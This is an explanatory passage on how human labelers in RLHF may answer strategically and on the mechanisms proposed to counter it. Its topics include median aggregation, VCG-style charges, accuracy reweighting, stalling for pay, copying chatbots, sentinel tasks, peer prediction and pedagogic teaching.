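Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, extends the median to many features. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.)

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that person's comparisons.
2. Build a range of plausible weights around each estimate. The range narrows as the labeler answers more comparisons.
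3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median weight on each feature across labelers.
4. Choose the system that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The method assumes that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. It then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Labelers gain nothing by lying about a feature, for the same reason that Cleo couldn't move the median in her favor.

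But features often compete, and a teacher can then benefit from lying. Suppose the only options are the two responses from the Ana and Ben example. Response A scores 0.5 on both accuracy and brevity, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.45 | B |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.9 | A |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |
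| Median of honest reports | 0.8 | 0.45 | A |
| Median if Ana reports 0 for brevity | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |

Ana gets the response she prefers by hiding that she cares about brevity. If the developer could adjust accuracy and brevity independently, the system would maximize both, and Ana would have no reason to lie.

When the assumption holds, the most a labeler can gain by lying is

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

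with probability at least 1 − δ. Some gain remains possible because the learner has to estimate the weights from noisy answers. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit, apart from changes in κ, which measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the systems that the developer might choose. Every such system matters, including bad ones, because a lie could lead to any of them.

The upper bound on lost welfare has two parts. One grows in proportion to k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms, so if the number of labelers k doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons n to keep this part constant. The other shrinks as k grows, in proportion to √(d/k), and accounts for the difference between the median, which the method uses, and the average, which the developer wants. The same bound holds if labelers follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Such a labeler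 may exaggerate how much they care about a feature but will not lie about whether they like or dislike it.

The √(d/k) part is too optimistic for lopsided preferences. Suppose 80% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.12 and the median is −0.1, so the method removes a feature that would raise total welfare, and recruiting more labelers won't change that. The students who need information about grants would lose out here as well. The median is close to the average only when the two coincide in the population, as they do when the distribution is symmetric, but the proof treats them as close for a broad class of distributions.

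### Charging or reweighting labelers

Another approach is to penalize lying. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask labelers for probabilities instead of choices. In their example, one labeler gives response 1 a 60% chance of being better, and everyone else gives it 20%. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each response and rescales the two numbers to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, response 1 ends up at 33%. If the first labeler instead claims 87%, it ends up at 60%, which is that labeler's true opinion, no matter how many others disagree.

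Park and colleagues remove this incentive with a charge modeled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. Each labeler pays for the harm their report does to the others. In the medical chatbot example, each person's loss is the squared distance between the result and the setting they want. Without Cleo, the best result for Ana and Ben would be 0.3, with a combined loss of 0.02.

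| Cleo reports | Result | Cleo's own loss | Charge | Total cost to Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.113 |

The lie nearly doubles Cleo's cost. But she pays something even when she is honest, while Ben, who wants the middle setting, pays nothing, so people with unusual views might reasonably object. The developer also needs the power to charge labelers, which Park and colleagues suggest doing through taxes or reduced pay. The mechanism assumes that people weigh money against results in the same way, so a labeler who is rich enough, or whose employer wants a particular result, may pay to steer the result anyway.

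A VCG mechanism usually requires people to state exact values or costs. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the mechanism to people who only state preferences between options. The paper applies it to resource allocation, not RLHF.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward. In each round, labelers give the probability that one response is better than another. The developer later observes which response customers preferred and multiplies each labeler's weight by

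1 − α × (the labeler's average squared error),

where α sets how harsh the penalty is. A labeler who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming 100%, so honesty preserves more weight. Over T rounds, the extra error compared with always following the best labeler grows like √T, whereas under plain averaging it can grow in proportion to T.

The median fails in Hao and Duan's model because labelers there want the developer to use the number they report, whatever it is. They gain by settling on a common number, which may be nobody's real opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labelers are more likely to care about how the finished system behaves. In that case, someone could answer honestly for months to gain influence, then lie about the one topic that matters to them. Hao and Duan's method also treats customers' reactions as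 the right answer, so a labeler who rejects a response that customers wrongly like will lose influence. They tested it only on simulated labelers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) similarly gives honest workers more influence or more pay in the long run.

| Method | What labelers must want | What the developer must have |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | A system that suits them | Features that it can adjust independently |
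| Charges for harm to others | A result close to their view, at an acceptable price | The power to charge labelers |
| Reweighting by accuracy | Influence for its own sake | A later outcome that shows who was right |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes older peer-prediction payments, which reward honest opinions even when nobody can observe the right answer. These payments might not stop a labeler who cares more about steering the system than about the money. The defenses described earlier work whatever the liar's motive, but only if the share of corrupted labels stays below a limit. Averaging gives almost everyone a reason to exaggerate, so the share of false labels could exceed any such limit.

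### How often do labelers lie?

There is little evidence that teachers lie to steer the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive to lie from voting theory but don't measure how many labelers act on it. Hao and Duan point to strategic behavior in other settings, such as users who give a rating of 0 or 10 to move an average and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain.

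*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), which combines an online experiment with a survey, is a closer comparison. Participants, even those in groups that might seem naive, such as older people, changed their behavior when they believed this would get them better recommendations. But they were shaping their own recommendations, whereas a paid labeler may never use the chatbot and may not care how it turns out.

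*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that labelers answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Most labelers probably don't know this, and someone who provides one comparison in a thousand has little influence. The risk is greater when the teachers are companies, campaign groups or regulators with a stake in the result. It is also greater on narrow topics, where a person who supplies 1% of all comparisons might supply half of the relevant ones.

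Developers could test for strategic answers by telling one random group of labelers that the system will use the average of their ratings, and another group that it will use the median. If people are exaggerating to steer the result, ratings should be more extreme in the group that expects an average. Sincere mistakes should produce much the same ratings in both groups.

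## What if the teacher stalls, saves effort or answers in order to teach?

Teachers' answers can mislead a learner even when the teachers don't want to change the final result. A labeler paid per answer earns more if the learner needs more answers. A labeler who finds the work tedious can save effort by clicking without reading. An overseer who wants the learner to succeed may choose the answer that teaches it most, which isn't always the answer they would otherwise give.

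### Stalling for more pay

Yan and Zhang (2024), in *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, study a labeler who wants to sell as many answers as possible before the model is finished, perhaps because the model will then take over the labeler's job. The learner has a list of possible rules and a pool of cases to ask about, and can ask about each case only once. The labeler knows the right rule and must either answer truthfully or abstain. The labeler earns one unit per answer and nothing for abstaining, but is paid only if the replies single out the right rule.

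Suppose the labeler's limit on response length is one of 16 values, and the learner can ask whether a given length is too long or whether it is exactly the limit. Binary search with the "too long" questions takes four answers. If the labeler abstains on all of those questions, the learner has to try the values one by one and may pay for 15 answers. With 1,024 possible values, the labeler can sell up to 1,023 answers instead of 10. Yan and Zhang use a similar construction to prove that abstaining can increase the number of paid answers exponentially.

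But an abstention also gives something away. The table adapts an example of theirs, with five possible rules for judging three responses.

| | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Rule 2 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Rule 3 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Rule 4 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Rule 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The labeler abstains on X. Rules 1 and 2 differ only on X, as do rules 3 and 4, so no later answer can separate the rules in either pair. If one of those four rules were right, the labeler would have given up all chance of payment by abstaining. The right rule must therefore be rule 5, and the learner has found it without buying any answers. A learner that ignored the abstention would have paid for two answers.

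Yan and Zhang's algorithm keeps a list of the rules that fit the answers and that the remaining questions could still single out. It always asks the question that splits this list most evenly. To judge how well this works, they calculate how many answers the learner must buy if both sides play as well as possible:

cost = min over questions of max over replies of (price of the reply + cost of what remains).

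The cost is zero once a single rule is left on the list. They also define a simpler measure, the global identification cost, which is the number of answers a learner would have to buy in the worst case if it knew in advance how the labeler would reply to every question. This is never more than the cost of the full game. With G for this measure and N possible rules, the algorithm buys at most

G × ln N + 1

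answers. For a million rules, that is about 14 times the minimum for any deterministic learner. The bound can be loose. With 16 length limits it allows for 42 paid answers, though 15 are enough.

This algorithm can go wrong when the labeler is honestly unsure. If rule 1 is right and the labeler really can't judge X, the learner will wrongly settle on rule 5. It could check by asking about Y and Z, since each of the other rules rejects one of them, but it would then need the two answers it had avoided asking for. Yan and Zhang guarantee that the learner finds the right rule only if the labeler's replies leave that rule identifiable. For other labelers, they guarantee only that the learner stops before exceeding the bound.

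How much a labeler can earn also depends on the payment terms. Suppose each question asks for separate verdicts on accuracy and tone. If answering either part earns the full fee, the labeler can sometimes collect a fee for every case in the pool, even if each part would take only one answer to settle on its own. If the fee is due only when the labeler answers both parts, and the rules for accuracy and tone are unrelated, the labeler can't earn more than the two parts would earn as separate jobs.

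Yan and Zhang don't measure how often labelers stall, but they cite research on apprenticeships in which masters deliberately taught slowly. Paying labelers a fixed fee for the finished job would remove the incentive to stall in order to sell more answers, though it wouldn't help with an employee who stalls to delay their own replacement.

### Labelers who let a chatbot do the work

There is much better evidence that labelers save effort. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that firms supplying contractors to OpenAI have dismissed several for using AI to do their work. According to an internal document, reviewers should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive words and very fast work. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses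 at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they don't show how common such behavior is.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The paper cites two earlier estimates that roughly a third of workers used such models for writing tasks. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

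These figures are for written text, where style can reveal that a worker used a chatbot. A click on "A is better" has no style to examine, so copying a chatbot's preferences is probably harder to detect.

Labelers may also follow a model's suggestions without trying to save effort. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them often enough to move the overall pattern of labels towards the model's. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Developers who test a model against labels like these will overestimate how good it is.

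### Why paying for accuracy stops working

The obvious remedy is to pay labelers for correct answers. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this becomes more and more expensive as the model that suggests the answers improves. Suppose the model is wrong with probability p, and a labeler who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). The submitted answer is then correct with probability

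1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If a share p of the model's outputs are wrong, a labeler who approves everything is already right 1 − p of the time, so checking can raise the labeler's accuracy by at most p. In the simplest case, a labeler who puts in effort e catches a mistake with probability q(e) = e, and that effort costs the labeler e²/2 dollars. If each correct answer earns R dollars, the labeler does best by choosing e = pR. The table shows the R needed to get labelers to catch half of the model's mistakes, which costs them only about 13 cents of effort per task.

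| Model's error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 |

More elaborate rules can slow this growth but not stop it. Yin and colleagues prove that, under any rule that bases pay only on accuracy, the pay needed for a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. Their result also covers random spot checks. Paying labelers for agreeing with the model would be even worse, since they would lose money by correcting its mistakes.

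Their solution is to plant mistakes in a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks. In these, the labeler sees a suggestion that the developer knows is wrong, and earns a bonus b for correcting it. In the simplest case, the labeler now chooses e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the model's error rate. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $10, labelers again catch half of the mistakes. The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per task, however good the model is, but the developer also has to pay for the sentinels and any basic wage.

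Labelers mustn't be able to recognize a sentinel without checking the suggestion. Yin and colleagues suggest making sentinels either by altering the model's output or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to make in large numbers but may look unnatural. Real mistakes look natural, but there is a limited supply of them.

In simulations, combining sentinels with a careful choice of tasks cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% with survey data and about 70% with protein data. The simulated labelers responded to pay exactly as assumed in the theory, so real savings could be smaller.

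A sentinel also needs a right answer, and many preference questions don't have one. A developer could test whether labelers check facts by planting a false statement in one of two responses, but has no similar way to test whether they consider tone. Labelers who noticed this might check the facts carefully and guess about everything else.

### Checking labelers against themselves

For questions without a right answer, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether labelers give the same answer when asked again. In its model, a labeler judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others. Suppose careful people never change their minds, but tastes differ enough that a careful labeler agrees with an expert only 70% of the time. A labeler who flips a coin on 40% of pairs will agree with the expert 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5). It takes many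 checks to detect a difference of 8 percentage points.

A labeler who judges each pair twice and is careless at random each time will give matching answers 68% of the time, compared with 100% for a careful labeler. The match rate was also 68% in the small chatbot retest described earlier, but people who change their answers because they are unsure would produce it too. Repeat tests also miss labelers who are careless in a consistent way.

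Liu and colleagues then ask how a developer should base pay on such checks. The developer could offer a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, or pay that rises in proportion to the labeler's score. Either way, it does worse than if it could see effort directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks roughly like 1/√n under the fixed bonus and like 1/n under proportional pay, so a hundred times as many checks would cut it about tenfold under the first and a hundredfold under the second. The result assumes that labelers can choose any level of effort. When they can choose only between a few levels, earlier work found that a fixed bonus is better.

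### Paying labelers to agree with each other

Peer-prediction payments depend on how each person's answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, Ana and Ben compare the same two responses and each earn $1 if they agree. Suppose anyone who reads both responses has a 90% chance of recognizing the better one. If Ana and Ben both read the responses and answer honestly, they agree 82% of the time, and neither can gain by guessing.

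But if they both always choose the response on the left, they agree every time without reading anything. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and both earn more than they would if both answered honestly. Economists call it uninformative because the answers don't depend on the content of the responses.

Paying for agreement can also discourage people from reporting unusual opinions. If Ana thinks a response is poor but expects Ben to approve nearly everything, she earns more by approving it too.

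Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, remove the reward for choosing the same side by adding a penalty. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. Write 1 for choosing the response named first and −1 for choosing the other. Ana earns

(Ana × Ben) − (Ana × Cleo).

If Ana prefers A to B, this suggests that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect Ben to prefer C to B and Cleo to prefer A to C. If each of these has a 60% chance, Ana expects to get 0.4 if she is honest and −0.4 if she lies. If everyone always picks the first response, she gets 1 − 1 = 0, and if everyone flips a coin, she gets 0 on average.

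The scheme can't stop all three labelers from reversing their answers, because doing so pays exactly as much as honesty. No scheme can pay more for honest answers than for completely reversed ones without extra information about how common each answer should be. But labelers have no obvious reason to agree on reversing everything.

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on 249 people's real rankings of sushi. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers chose people with similar backgrounds because the theory assumes labelers have broadly similar tastes. Someone whose pay depends on two people with opposite tastes may earn more by lying.

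*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer scheme that needs only two labelers. Each ranks the same items and earns money for every pair that both put in the same order. If one labeler is honest, the other has the best chance of reaching any given level of pay by being honest too, so even someone who dislikes risk has no reason to lie. Two honest labelers also earn more than two who share another strategy, provided that labelers can't coordinate on something like the order in which the items appear. A developer can stop them from using that order by shuffling the items separately for each labeler, but both could still rank responses by length.

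A shared chatbot is a bigger threat to these schemes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all submit the preferences of one chatbot, which ranks A, B and C consistently and is equally likely to put them in any order. Each would earn 0.67 on average under the three-person scheme, compared with 0.4 for honest work, because the chatbot's answers never conflict. The proof that honesty pays best assumes that each person acts only on their own impression.

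Evidence from people is also discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which crowdworkers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. The workers gave fewer truthful reports than people with no incentive to be honest, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false ones. The game used an earlier payment scheme, and newer ones might do better, but a developer should compare any such scheme with a flat fee before relying on it.

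### Answering in order to teach

Some overseers change their answers to help the learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to cross a park. The robot knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic person, who wants to teach, walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

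A learner can also be literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching. Fisac and colleagues proposed the pedagogic kind in 2017 and called it "pragmatic". If the person walks on the pavement, a pedagogic learner concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if they could. In the table, grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at the start.

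| Person | Learner | Learner's certainty that grass is forbidden, after seeing pavement | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% | 100% of the time |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 67% | 100% of the time |
| Literal | Literal | 67% | 75% of the time |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 100% | 75% of the time |

The pedagogic learner becomes certain after a single demonstration, whether or not the person is teaching. If the person is literal, the learner is wrong in a third of the cases where it sees pavement, and later evidence can't correct the mistake because the learner is already completely certain. A literal learner watching a pedagogic person is only less sure than it could be.

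Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in general. In any task where the person and the learner share the same goal, the four combinations rank from best to worst as in the table, with ties possible. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic learner is the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal learner.
2. The pedagogic person has adjusted their behavior to help a literal learner, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person.
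3. The literal learner is the best possible response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pedagogic learner.

It is therefore safer to treat a teacher as literal when the developer doesn't know which kind they are.

The second step depends on teachers knowing what helps. An overseer who thinks a response with one invented citation deserves 40 out of 100 might give it 0 to stop the chatbot from inventing sources. If the chatbot learns to avoid citations altogether, the exaggerated score has made things worse.

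Milli and Dragan tested the theory on data from 60 people who moved around a grid with three colors of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Half of the conditions rewarded people only for their own score, while the other half also rewarded them for the score of someone who would learn from watching them. As predicted, a pedagogic learner watching people who weren't teaching did worse than a literal learner watching people who were. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner even when people were trying to teach, although that difference could be chance.

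One reason is that people didn't teach as consistently as the model assumed. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of those trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed. Giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people's behavior didn't help. A model can predict actions better overall and still be worse at the distinctions that reveal what someone wants.

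These were demonstrations in a simple game, so they are only indirect evidence about how overseers compare chatbot responses.

### Telling the motives apart

Suppose a labeler skips a long pair of responses about insurance law. If the labeler is stalling, the skip suggests that the answer would have been useful, and it may rule out some candidates, as in the example with five rules. If the labeler is saving effort, the skip shows only that the responses were long. A labeler who wants to teach may have skipped the pair because both responses were so odd that either choice would give the learner the wrong idea. An honest labeler may not know enough about insurance law to choose.

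A definite choice is just as ambiguous. A strong preference for A could be a sincere judgment, a random click, a chatbot's opinion or a deliberate exaggeration. A developer can narrow down the possibilities by repeating questions, planting errors and changing what the labeler stands to gain. The table shows what to expect from each kind of labeler.

| Labeler | Same pair again, with sides swapped | Planted error | Change that should alter the behavior |
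|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly unsure | Often skips again | Catches it if they know the subject | Time to look things up |
| Stalling | Can be perfectly consistent | Catches it or skips it | A fixed fee instead of pay per answer |
| Clicking at random | Often changes the answer | Misses about half | A bonus for catching errors |
| Copying a chatbot | Usually gives the same answer | Misses what the chatbot misses | A bonus for errors that chatbots miss |
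| Teaching | Usually gives the same answer | Catches it | Knowing that no system will learn from the answers |

Stalling is the hardest to confirm, because a labeler can always claim not to know. A developer can look for it by comparing skip rates on questions that specialists consider equally difficult but whose answers would be more or less useful to the learner. An honest labeler should skip both kinds about equally often, while a staller will skip more of the informative ones. This works only if the labeler can tell which questions are informative, but a labeler who can't tell will also be bad at stalling.

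To detect teaching, a developer can copy the design of the grid experiment by telling one random group of labelers that a system will learn from their scores and another that the scores are only for a report. If the first group gives more extreme scores to the same responses, some of its members are probably exaggerating to teach. They might also be trying to steer the result, as in the previous section. To test for that, the developer can ask each labeler to score responses for a system that will learn from that labeler alone. Labelers then have no need to exaggerate to outweigh other people, but they still have a reason to exaggerate if they want to teach.
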